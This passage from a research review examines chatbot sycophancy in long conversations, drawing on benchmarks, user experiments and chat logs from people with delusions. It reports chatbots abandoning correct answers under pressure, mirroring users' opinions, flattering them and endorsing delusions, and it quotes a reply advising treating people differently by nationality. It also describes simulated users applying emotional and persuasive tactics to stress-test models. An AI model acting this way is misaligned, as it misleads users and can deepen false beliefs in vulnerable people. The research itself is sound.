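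But a chatbot that gives a wrong answer misleads the user just as much whether or not its reasoning still contains the right one. Some replies that did not count as flips were also harmful. In 16 of the 38 stereotype conversations in which Gemini 3.1 Pro did not flip, it still advised treating someone differently because of the group they belong to. One reply told the user that they didn't have to believe everyone in a country was out to get them, but should act as if it were true.

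To describe this, an averaging model would need at least two numbers for the chatbot's position instead of one, the first for what its reply asserts and the second for the answer it would return to. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* reached a similar conclusion from conversations between models.

### How much depends on the simulated user

SPINE's totals apply to users who push as hard and as cleverly as Claude Sonnet 5 can. Tang and colleagues weakened the user in several ways and measured how often DeepSeek V4 Pro flipped on the false assumptions.

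| Simulated user | Flipped by turn 5 | Flipped by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with 24 tactics | 50% | 92% |
| Smaller model (Claude Haiku 4.5) with 24 tactics | 46% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with 4 tactics | 33% | 81% |
| SYCON Bench's fixed scripts | 20% | stopped at turn 5 |

After five turns, the smaller model had done almost as well as the larger one, but by turn 25 it was 17 points behind. The user with only four tactics started more slowly and then partly caught up, so it ranked below the smaller model at turn 5 but above it at turn 25.

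The chatbot's position weakened most often when the simulated user tried an emotional tactic, on 44% of those turns compared with 22% of turns that used plain disagreement. When the dispute was about a false assumption, the position weakened 80% of the time after the user said the exchange made them feel stupid or dismissed. These figures don't prove that emotion was the cause, because the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have saved some for moments when the chatbot was already wavering. But they matter for long personal conversations, where people often express emotion without trying to win an argument.

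Different models are also vulnerable to different kinds of pushback. Huang and Zhang compared pushback that states the opposite opinion with pushback that only questions the model's answer. Models' rankings under the two kinds were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. Compared with no pushback, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed a hedged doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt had the larger effect (22 points versus 13). Most of the formal models assume a single agreement bias per language model, which can't describe both effects.

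Some flips would have happened without pushback. On some of Huang and Zhang's longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 26% of the time when asked again with no message in between. A test that didn't measure this baseline would count those changes as sycophancy. If it repeated the question every turn, they would accumulate in the total like the constant 5% in the first table.

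The arithmetic problems also show why it matters whether a model flips toward the right answer or away from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 would both get a high flip rate, but only Haiku was sycophantic in any useful sense. Under pushback, Sonnet usually reworked the problem in writing, and when it did, its final answer was correct at least 85% of the time under most wordings. It abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku mostly switched without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

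Errors by an automated judge accumulate in the same way, because SPINE ends a conversation at the first reply that the judge labels a flip. If the judge mislabeled 1% of the replies that held firm, a chatbot that never flipped would be recorded as flipping in 22% of conversations after 25 turns. A human annotator agreed with 88 of the 100 verdicts they checked, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 1%. GPT-5.6 Terra's results on stereotypes are somewhat reassuring, because the judge found no flips in the model's first 500 replies.

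### Ordinary conversations

Few people spend 25 turns insisting on a single claim. The simulated users in FIGS instead want something from the chatbot, such as help justifying manipulated test data before a performance review. They pressure it as a person might, by repeating the request, mentioning their experience or saying how upset they are. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies, which Pulipaka and colleagues count as ten turns and this report counts as five. A judge model then reads the whole conversation, and it doesn't penalize the chatbot for being warm or for changing its position when that is warranted.

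| Model | Sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% |

These rates are higher than a typical user would see, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of every scenario and kept the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed if it failed only one. About two thirds of the failures were mild enough that removing one clause would have fixed the reply. Models failed most often in conversations about family and friends (57%) and least often in those about science and technology (30%), perhaps because a chatbot can check a technical claim more easily than a user's account of a quarrel.

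The judge also quoted the sentence that showed each failure most clearly, and these quotes show where in the conversation the failures occurred. The second row of the next table uses those positions to estimate the chance of failure per turn. The calculation uses the average failure rate of 47% and assumes that the quoted failure was always the first one.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
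|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of quoted failures | 6% | 17% | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| Implied chance of a first failure | 3% | 8% | 11% | 15% | 22% |

On these figures, the chance of a failure rises on every turn, to about seven times its starting value. Later failures were also worse, with 28–31% of those quoted from the third to fifth replies serious enough to change the substance of the advice, compared with 14% of those from the first.

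But the assumption behind the second row makes the rise look steeper than it is. The judge quotes only the clearest failure, so a conversation that first went wrong on reply 2 and got worse on reply 5 counts only under reply 5. Each scenario also has a plan for how the user's pressure develops, and the first reply comes before the user has pushed back. If the same chatbot faced the pressure of turn 5 on turn 1, it might fail just as often.

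To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the user's messages the same and replace one of the chatbot's earlier replies. Huang and Zhang did something close to this over a single pushback. They replaced the model's earlier answer with other texts that reached the same verdict, with or without reasons. When the user stated an opposing opinion, including reasons reduced the effect of the pushback by only about 3 percentage points on average. Without pushback, the reasons did more to keep the model consistent with a verdict it would not usually have given. So a model's earlier replies influence its later ones, though here they mostly made it more likely to stick to its verdict. Over a long conversation, the same tendency could preserve an early concession as easily as a correct answer.

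Individual results in FIGS are noisy. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran the same scenario twice with the same model, the verdict changed in 29% of the pairs. Across 100 scenarios the changes mostly cancelled out, and the overall rate moved by only 3 to 5 points. A researcher who changed something, replayed one conversation and saw a different ending could easily mistake this noise for the effect of the change.

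### Positions on contested topics

SPINE and FIGS measure whether a model keeps to a position that the evidence supports. A contested question may have no such position, so the more natural measure is how far the model mirrors its user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, mostly political, economic and philosophical, with a few scientific ones such as vaccine safety. For each topic, Claude Opus 4.6 played one user who agreed with a claim, one who disagreed and one who was undecided, for five turns each. The user kept asking for the model's opinion in half of the conversations and argued a case without asking for it in the other half.

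A model counted as mirroring on a topic if it ended up agreeing with the user who agreed and disagreeing with the user who disagreed. The median model mirrored on 50% of topics when asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 34% to 95%. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, which rose only from 5% to 8%, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which fell from 32% to 24%.

The judge based these verdicts on only the last reply in each conversation. For 300 of the conversations, Nogueira and colleagues also had the judge assess every reply separately, which gives one of the few turn-by-turn records of a model's stated position.

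| | Sides with the user on turn 1 | Sides with the user on turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for an opinion | 22% | 71% |
| User argues a case | 41% | 78% |

Debate seems to make models side with the user more often at the first turn, but after that it has much the same effect per turn as direct questions. In data from Nogueira and colleagues, the number of conversations in which the model had not yet sided with the user fell by about 63% between turn 1 and turn 5 in both cases. If the model were equally likely to give in at each turn and never switched back, that would be a chance of about 22% per turn. The paper draws a slightly different conclusion, that debate makes models sycophantic at once while direct questions wear them down gradually.

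Not all of this movement is sycophancy, because models often begin by saying they hold no opinions and then take a side when pressed. When an undecided user kept asking, they took a side in 96% of cases by turn 4. Half of the committed users argued for each claim and half against it, so a model that only revealed a fixed opinion would side with the user about half of the time. A rise from 22% to 50% could therefore happen without any mirroring. But to reach 71%, models must have mirrored the user in at least 42% of conversations, and to reach 78%, in at least 56%.

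The study also tested how much a prior position protects a model from being persuaded. The researchers picked cases in which a model had taken a side with an undecided user, then had a user argue for the opposite side. Claude Opus 4.6, playing the user, flipped 71% of these positions, and Sabiazinho-4, a much smaller model, flipped 59%. When the model had started out neutral, they won it over in 84% and 77% of cases, so a prior position lowered their success rates by only 13 and 18 percentage points. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking) gave up their positions only 6–27% of the time regardless of who was arguing, which corresponds to low susceptibility in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

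Repeating an identical set-up gave the same verdict in only 79% of pairs, so a change on a single topic is weak evidence of a real shift. The averages are more reliable, but they cover only five turns. At turn 5, between a fifth and a third of the models' replies still did not side with the user, and nobody knows whether the models in those conversations would have agreed by turn 25 or never.

### Stored context and user profiles

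When people return to a chatbot, it may carry over earlier conversations or a stored profile of them. To study how this affects responses, Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people, averaging about 90 queries each, in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They compared how five models gave personal advice and explained political topics with and without that history.

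The history made four of the five models more agreeable. A short user profile, like those produced by a chatbot's memory feature, had the largest effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 45%. Models reflected a user's political outlook more closely only when they could infer it accurately from the history. But some models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user, with agreement rising by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. For those models, a long conversation may in itself increase agreement.

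This differs from the pressure in SPINE because the participants weren't trying to change the chatbot's answers. In the equation for small effects, a stored profile could raise the constant push or the feedback gain before a new conversation begins, so the user would not necessarily start from zero. But the study compared having a history with having none, so it can't show whether agreement grew day by day or jumped as soon as the model had a profile.

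A model that ignored the history would miss real changes in what the user believes. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) wrote and generated 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, in which a user's beliefs sometimes change because of new evidence and sometimes for no good reason. They tested seven older models, including GPT-4o. The models that adapted most closely to the user were poor at resisting unwarranted drift, and those that kept to the facts tended to miss genuine changes of mind.

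### Escalating false beliefs

Most of these tests begin with a disagreement between the user and the chatbot, but Allan Brooks and ChatGPT didn't start that way, and ChatGPT had no correct answer to abandon until Brooks's theory had taken shape. Sam Paech's *Spiral-Bench* (2025) is closer to his case. Kimi K2 plays a trusting, suggestible user in 30 conversations of 20 turns, and a judge model records protective behaviour, such as pushback, and risky behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging a delusion. When the benchmark came out in August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87 out of 100, where higher is safer, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22, though both models are now more than a year old.

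Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used conversations of the same length in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, but also tested the ChatGPT app. Nearly all other tests send messages through the API, a direct connection for software developers that may lack the app's hidden instructions and memory. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, and two people and a language model graded each one. The results differed considerably between the app and the API. In the app, GPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o, but it still did both to a substantial degree.

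They also found that a behaviour could build up in some conversations and fade in others, even when its average level was the same. An average over 20 turns hides this difference, which the formal models are meant to predict. When they tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed, so a feedback gain estimated from one month's conversations might not apply to the next.

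## How far do people's beliefs move?

Jiang and colleagues found that a chatbot can yield to its user while the user's belief barely changes. They gave each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children, and recorded their opinions before and after they read or argued about it. One group read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web. The other two groups argued for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite side. For one of these groups, the chatbot also had a profile of each participant, including age, occupation, attitudes on related subjects and written opinion on the topic.

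| Average change on a five-point scale | Person | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Read a fixed statement | 0.75 | none |
| Argued with the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Argued with the personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

After adjusting for topic, people who argued with the standard chatbot changed by 0.12 points more than people who only read a statement, and people who argued with the personalised chatbot changed by 0.18 points more. Either difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between the person's and the chatbot's positions still halved, from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mainly because the chatbot's position moved.

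These figures measure how far each opinion moved in either direction, so opposite shifts could not cancel out as they would in an ordinary average. The flat result is therefore less likely to hide two groups of users whose opinions moved in opposite directions. But the opinions of people who only read a statement also moved by 0.75 points, and that much movement could easily hide a small effect of the conversation.

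The evidence is thin for Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that personalisation amplified the shifts in both the people and the chatbot. The personalised chatbot moved 0.29 points further than the standard one, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the people moved only 0.06 points further. The most suggestive result is that six people swapped positions with the personalised chatbot, while only one did with the standard chatbot.

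The researchers also had a language model label each turn for changes of stance. The rate of such changes fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn for people and 1.1 for the chatbot, and after turn 20 both mostly kept the same stance. Many people wavered early on and then returned to their first opinion, much as the anchor in the Friedkin–Johnsen model would predict. However, the later turns come only from people who kept talking, so part of the decline may reflect how they differed from those who stopped earlier.

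Participants noticed only some of the chatbot's movement. The measured gap between their position and the chatbot's shrank by 44% of the scale, but their ratings of how similar the two positions were rose by only 29% of the scale. A user who misses such a shift might mistake the chatbot's later agreement for an independent opinion. This chatbot began by disagreeing, so the experiment can't show what happens to people whose chatbot agrees with them from the start.

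### Agreement compared with criticism

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot affirmed them rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the other group did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

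In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The differences were larger, at 1.55 to 2.07 points for people's belief that they were in the right and 1.04 to 1.34 for their willingness to make amends. People may hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones, so these larger differences don't show that the effect shrinks over eight turns. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to either outcome, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a person instead of an AI.

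None of these experiments had a group that received no advice. In the imagined quarrels, the non-sycophantic reply followed an online community's verdict that the user was in the wrong. So the differences of 1.55 to 2.07 points combine the effect of affirmation with the effect of criticism. Affirmation might have raised people's ratings by a point or more, or it might have had no effect while criticism lowered them.

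Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, reports that the first experiment covered gun control and the second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The control group in the first experiment talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

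The third experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts changed how extreme and certain people's beliefs were, while validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This agrees with Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery experiment, where the choice of examples mattered more than praise, and supports Chandra and colleagues' model of sycophancy as the selection of evidence. Removing a chatbot's compliments but leaving its one-sided facts might therefore make it less pleasant without making it much safer.

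### When sycophantic advice brings people closer together

The chatbots that shifted political attitudes had instructions to validate the user. An ordinary chatbot also brings up facts and objections, and these might outweigh its bias. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this on 1,510 people and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how strongly to support a policy. Each person faced ten of the decisions and first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to one designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking to a more sycophantic version. The conversations lasted about three minutes and nine messages (four to five turns).

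The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. On average, people moved away from their initial leaning, although taking the chatbot's selection of considerations at face value should have moved them further toward it.

| | Considerations supporting the user | Gap between people leaning opposite ways |
|---|---|---|
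| No chatbot | none | 1.03 standard deviations |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The gap with the ordinary chatbot was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than with no chatbot, far more than chance would explain. With the more sycophantic chatbot, it was about the same as with none. Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, though at ordinary levels another effect outweighed it. But 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

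The most likely explanation is that the chatbot told people something useful. When a decision had a correct answer, people came closer to it after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The gap also narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, like the informed user in the Bayesian model. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than the rest, which supports this idea, although they might just trust chatbots more.

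These results give a rough estimate of how quickly a lean fades. If each turn with the ordinary chatbot removed the same share of the gap, that share was about 5%. In the equation for small effects, the return rate would then exceed the feedback gain by about 0.05. But no participant discussed the same decision twice, so nobody knows whether the lean would have kept shrinking.

The setting also makes the result weaker evidence about delusions. Most people can change their minds about an investment without much discomfort, and a chatbot has plenty of information about investing, whereas its only information about a user's manager comes from the user. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to a person's identity. They also note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models without special instructions.

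### Opinion, certainty, trust and willingness to return

The experiments measure four things that are easy to confuse, and the formal models treat them very differently.

| Measured in experiments | Counterpart in the models |
|---|---|
| Opinion | The side of 0 log-odds that the user is on, or her position on a scale |
| Certainty | Her distance from 0 log-odds |
| Trust | How far each reply moves her, which most models hold constant |
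| Willingness to return | Usually none, because the modeller chooses the number of turns |

For a yes-or-no claim, log-odds express a person's opinion and certainty as a single number. If someone's confidence in the claim rises from 73% to 95%, an experiment that records only which side she is on will show no change.

Other questions need two numbers, one for a person's position and one for their confidence in it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people moved away from their initial leanings and became more confident in their decisions at the same time. This can happen because a person can be very sure that a moderate amount is the right one to invest. A model that measures confidence by distance from the middle would predict that their confidence fell.

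Users' trust in a chatbot depends on how it agrees with them as well as how much. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot either adapted to their opinion or kept giving both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. When the chatbot was complimentary, people rated it as less authentic if it adapted than if it gave both sides (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale). When its tone was neutral, they rated it as more authentic if it adapted (4.09 against 3.71). Trust followed the same pattern. If trust determines how far each reply moves a user's opinion, a chatbot that agrees in a neutral tone could be more persuasive than one that agrees and adds compliments.

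Sun and Wang found no overall change in attitudes, but their test averaged supporters and sceptics of driverless cars together, so opposite shifts could have cancelled out. They also report that 68–73% of people kept or strengthened their opinion with the adapting chatbots, compared with 57–60% with the balanced ones. This is weak evidence that adapting strengthened anyone's opinion, because those percentages include everyone whose opinion did not change, and opinions strengthened slightly more on average with the balanced chatbots.

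People can recognise heavy flattery. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than mildly sycophantic ones, a very large difference. But in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People can apparently notice that a chatbot is pleasant without suspecting bias in the facts it chooses.

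The evidence is mixed on whether people are more willing to return to a chatbot that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people in the live chats rated the quality of its replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The two results are compatible if people prefer agreement to criticism but already get as much agreement as they want from ordinary chatbots.

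Users' willingness to return could matter even if a single conversation doesn't change their beliefs, because users who return take more turns. A model that assumes 1,000 turns leaves out why some users reach 1,000 and others stop at ten.

### Three weeks of conversations

Few experiments have followed people for longer than one sitting. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews several that lasted three to twelve weeks. In one, people had seven five-minute chats over three weeks and became less attracted to the chatbot and less open with it. In another, people who spent longer with ChatGPT over four weeks were lonelier and more dependent on it. These studies mostly measured social and emotional outcomes, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone came to believe something false.

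In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, people with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns, so anyone who completed all 12 exchanged 84 to 240 turns. They discussed personal situations in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

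| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Certainty in one's own perspective | No significant difference, and no rise over time |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Higher from the start, and rose faster |
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot for advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale |
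| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

The sycophantic chatbot left people more certain than the challenging one did. Its effect did not differ significantly from the neutral chatbot's, so much of that difference probably came from the challenging chatbot making people less certain. The same could be true of Cheng and colleagues' results, though they measured how much people believed they were in the right in a quarrel, rather than how certain they were of their views.

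Where people wanted to go for advice shifted early and then stayed that way, like the single early shift in the first section's example. Of the outcomes, only the feeling of being understood kept growing. The growth was slight, and a constant push would explain it just as well as compounding would.

The flat result for certainty is the best evidence so far against rapid compounding in ordinary users, but the study's design gave beliefs little chance to compound. People chose a topic for each session instead of returning to one claim, and the chatbot forgot every conversation when it ended, so only the user's memory could carry feedback from one session to the next. Allan Brooks, by contrast, spent three weeks on a single theory. Ibrahim and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the effects they found would intensify or plateau over months or years.

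### What ten turns can reveal about a thousand

A short experiment can establish the direction of an effect, identify which part of a reply causes it and rule out large effects, but it is much worse at ruling out small effects that accumulate. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of the standard chatbot with the fixed statement had a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.174 points. An effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Here that is 0.49 points, about an eighth of the scale's range.

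Suppose each point on the scale is worth one unit of log-odds, so that the midpoint means 50% and the top means 88%. In a ten-turn conversation, the experiment could reliably detect a push of about 0.05 log-odds per turn, but would almost certainly miss one a tenth as large. That smaller push would move a user from 50% to only 51% in ten turns, and detecting it would require about 8,000 people per group instead of just over 80.

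The table shows what the equation for small effects predicts for four users who start at 50% and receive this smaller push, 0.005 log-odds, on every turn.

| Turn | Lean fades by 5% per turn | Lean fades by 1% per turn | No fading | Lean grows by 0.1% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 52% | 58% | 62% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 62% | 99.3% | 99.98% |

The four users' beliefs are indistinguishable after ten turns, but by a thousand turns two users have levelled off at beliefs that wouldn't cause concern and the other two have become certain of theirs.

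Researchers would need about four million people per group to distinguish 1% fading from no fading after ten turns. After 100 turns, they would need about 600 per group if opinions were no noisier than in the short experiment. Opinions would probably be noisier, because people read the news and talk to friends over the weeks that 100 turns might take. Even so, making the conversation ten times longer helps far more than recruiting ten times as many people.

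Most of these experiments don't measure the return rate, because they record people's opinions only within minutes of the conversation, before the effect has had time to fade. If researchers asked again a week later, with no further contact, they could estimate how much of the effect lasts. An effect that disappears overnight could build up within one long session but not over a month of short ones.

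Participants in these experiments also talk for roughly as long as the researchers ask. Outside the laboratory, people choose when to stop, and those who continue for hundreds of turns may respond to agreement more strongly than most. Conlon and Schwardmann's result for weekly users is evidence against this, but using AI every week is very different from talking to it all day about one idea.

Even a large experiment can fail to show whether long conversations with a chatbot move people's beliefs closer together or further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the more sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, using about 10,000 decisions. Within the margin of error, the gap between opposite-leaning people could have shrunk by as much as 10% or grown by nearly 4% in four to five turns. If those rates continued on a single question, a user's lean would halve every 30 turns in the first case and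 double every 90 turns in the second.

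## What do the chat logs of people who developed delusions show?

The experiments on people mostly recruited volunteers without delusions. Nineteen people who say that chatbots harmed them have donated their chat logs, some of which contain tens of thousands of messages. Researchers can use these logs to estimate who influenced whom, and for how long.

### The feedback hypothesis

*Technological folie à deux* proposed that user and chatbot amplify each other's false beliefs, and that some people are more vulnerable to this. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, possibly because they give new information too much weight relative to what they already believed. If so, each agreeable reply would shift their beliefs further on the log-odds scale than it shifts other people's. Many are also isolated, so they hear fewer objections from other people.

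*Technological folie à deux* tested the idea on two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a user who worried that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch, and the user's level of paranoia varied between conversations. The other played the chatbot, with one of six personas that ranged from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy rated every message in the 300 ten-turn conversations for paranoia from 1 to 10.

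Each side's paranoia rating predicted the rating of the other's next message, even after controlling for the other's own previous rating. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. Their product is 0.17, so about a sixth of any rise in the simulated user's paranoia came back through the chatbot, which is a feedback gain in the sense used earlier. GPT-4o-mini wrote and graded both sides, and some of the chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia. The result shows that the model picks up paranoia from the conversation, but it provides little evidence about whether people do.

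### Old delusions with new content

Some researchers doubt that the chatbot contributes much. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long built books, films, music and new technology into their delusions. Nielsen and Osler trace this back to 1810, when a physician recorded James Tilly Matthews's belief that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. On this view, the illness produces delusions of persecution or grandeur and the person's surroundings only supply the details, so someone who might once have heard secret messages on the radio now finds them in ChatGPT.

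Nielsen and Osler argue that so many people use chatbots that clinics should be seeing far more cases if chatbots could cause psychosis in people with no vulnerability. They think it more plausible that chatbots aggravate existing problems, and that vulnerable people may seek out intense conversations. The small number of cases is a good argument against the idea that chatbots can cause psychosis in anyone. But chatbots could still cause it in a vulnerable few, since that would also produce few cases.

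Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) reply in *Characterizing the spiral* that a chatbot differs from earlier technology because it responds to the user. It copies the user's language, writes material for that user alone and validates ideas without checking them, so it may help to construct the delusion. Their framework is still untested. Carlbring and Andersson also accept that sycophancy may reinforce psychotic thinking, but the two groups disagree about how much the chatbot contributes to delusions.

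*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026) identified 73 mental health patients whose medical notes described relevant chatbot use or AI-related symptoms. It classed 28 as "AI psychosis", 28 as psychosis whose content merely concerned AI, and 17 as neutral. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" patients were in their first episode and that their median age was 27.5, compared with 36.5 for the patients with AI-related content.

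That pattern could mean that chatbots trigger first episodes in vulnerable people. But first episodes usually come in early adulthood, and young adults are heavy users of chatbots, so we would expect much the same pattern even if chatbots didn't trigger them. Clinical notes also rarely preserve the order in which things were said, whereas chat logs do.

### Nineteen people's conversations

Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes chat logs that a Stanford team led by Jared Moore collected from 19 people. Many of them came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories. Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. One participant died by suicide. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, although the team could not identify the model that nine participants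 used.

The team used a language model to check every message for 28 behaviours. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one behaviour the team counted as sycophantic. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. In 36.3%, they summarised what the user had just said to signal understanding. Such summaries don't necessarily go beyond the evidence, so the share of messages that are sycophantic in this report's sense is probably lower than 70%. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these people received more flattery than other users.

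After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations tended to go on more than twice as long as after other messages. They also went on more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. Such messages might keep some users talking for thousands of turns, a length no experiment has covered. Alternatively, people who are already attached to a chatbot might both talk longer and get more of these replies.

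Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages from the logs. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs. Chatbots tend to write much longer messages, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks, and a longer message has more room for an endorsement, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the chatbots led the users.

### How the model works

Mehta and colleagues' model predicts whether each message endorses a delusion from the messages before it. It has one equation for each speaker:

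log-odds for a user's message = user's baseline + β(chatbot to user) × z(chatbot to user) + β(user to self) × z(user to self)

log-odds for a chatbot's message = chatbot's baseline + β(user to chatbot) × z(user to chatbot) + β(chatbot to self) × z(chatbot to self)

Each z measures the accumulated past influence along one pathway, and β converts it into log-odds. The baselines and the βs vary from person to person around an average. The average baselines are −2.87 for users and −2.56 for chatbots, so with no earlier delusional messages, a user's message has a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion and a chatbot's has a 7% chance.

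Each store starts every conversation at zero and changes once for every message by the speaker being influenced:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

The impulse u counts new delusional messages. For the other party's influence on a speaker, u is the number of delusional messages the other party has sent since the speaker's last message. For a speaker's influence on itself, u is 1 if its previous message endorsed a delusion and 0 if not. The store decays at rate λ, with a half-life of ln 2 / λ messages. The decay applies to the new impulse as well as the old store, so an impulse of 1 has an effect of only β × e^(−λ) even on the next message.

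The table shows an example calculated with the average fitted values. The user and the chatbot both endorse a delusion in each of the first three turns, and neither does afterward.

| Chatbot's reply | Log-odds added by the user's messages | Log-odds added by its own earlier replies | Chance that it endorses the delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.67 | 46% |
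| 4 | 0.17 | 2.22 | 46% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.70 | 30% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.29 | 22% |

The effect of the chatbot's own replies accumulates quickly, while the user's influence hardly accumulates because little of it lasts from one reply to the next. If the user stops mentioning the delusion in turn 4, the chance of another endorsement stays at 46%, because the chatbot's third reply raised it about as much as the user's change of subject lowered it. If the chatbot endorses the delusion in reply 4, the chance for reply 5 is 53%, even though the user has by then sent two messages without mentioning it.

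### Strength and duration

To test whether influence runs in both directions, Mehta and colleagues removed the pathway from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. The full model fitted far better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 3,008 for three extra parameters, when a value above about 8 would be unusual by chance. This counts against the strongest form of the rival view, that the chatbot only supplies details. If it did only that, its endorsements should not improve predictions that already use the person's own earlier messages.

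However, the gain is small. Averaged over the users' 180,921 messages, it raises the probability that the model assigns to what the user wrote by about 0.8%. With this many messages, even a slight influence would be clearly detectable.

The strengths, half-lives and averages in the next table come from Mehta and colleagues. The two middle columns follow from their formula and show what one delusional message adds to the next message and to all later messages combined.

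| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in messages | Added to the next message | Added in total | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
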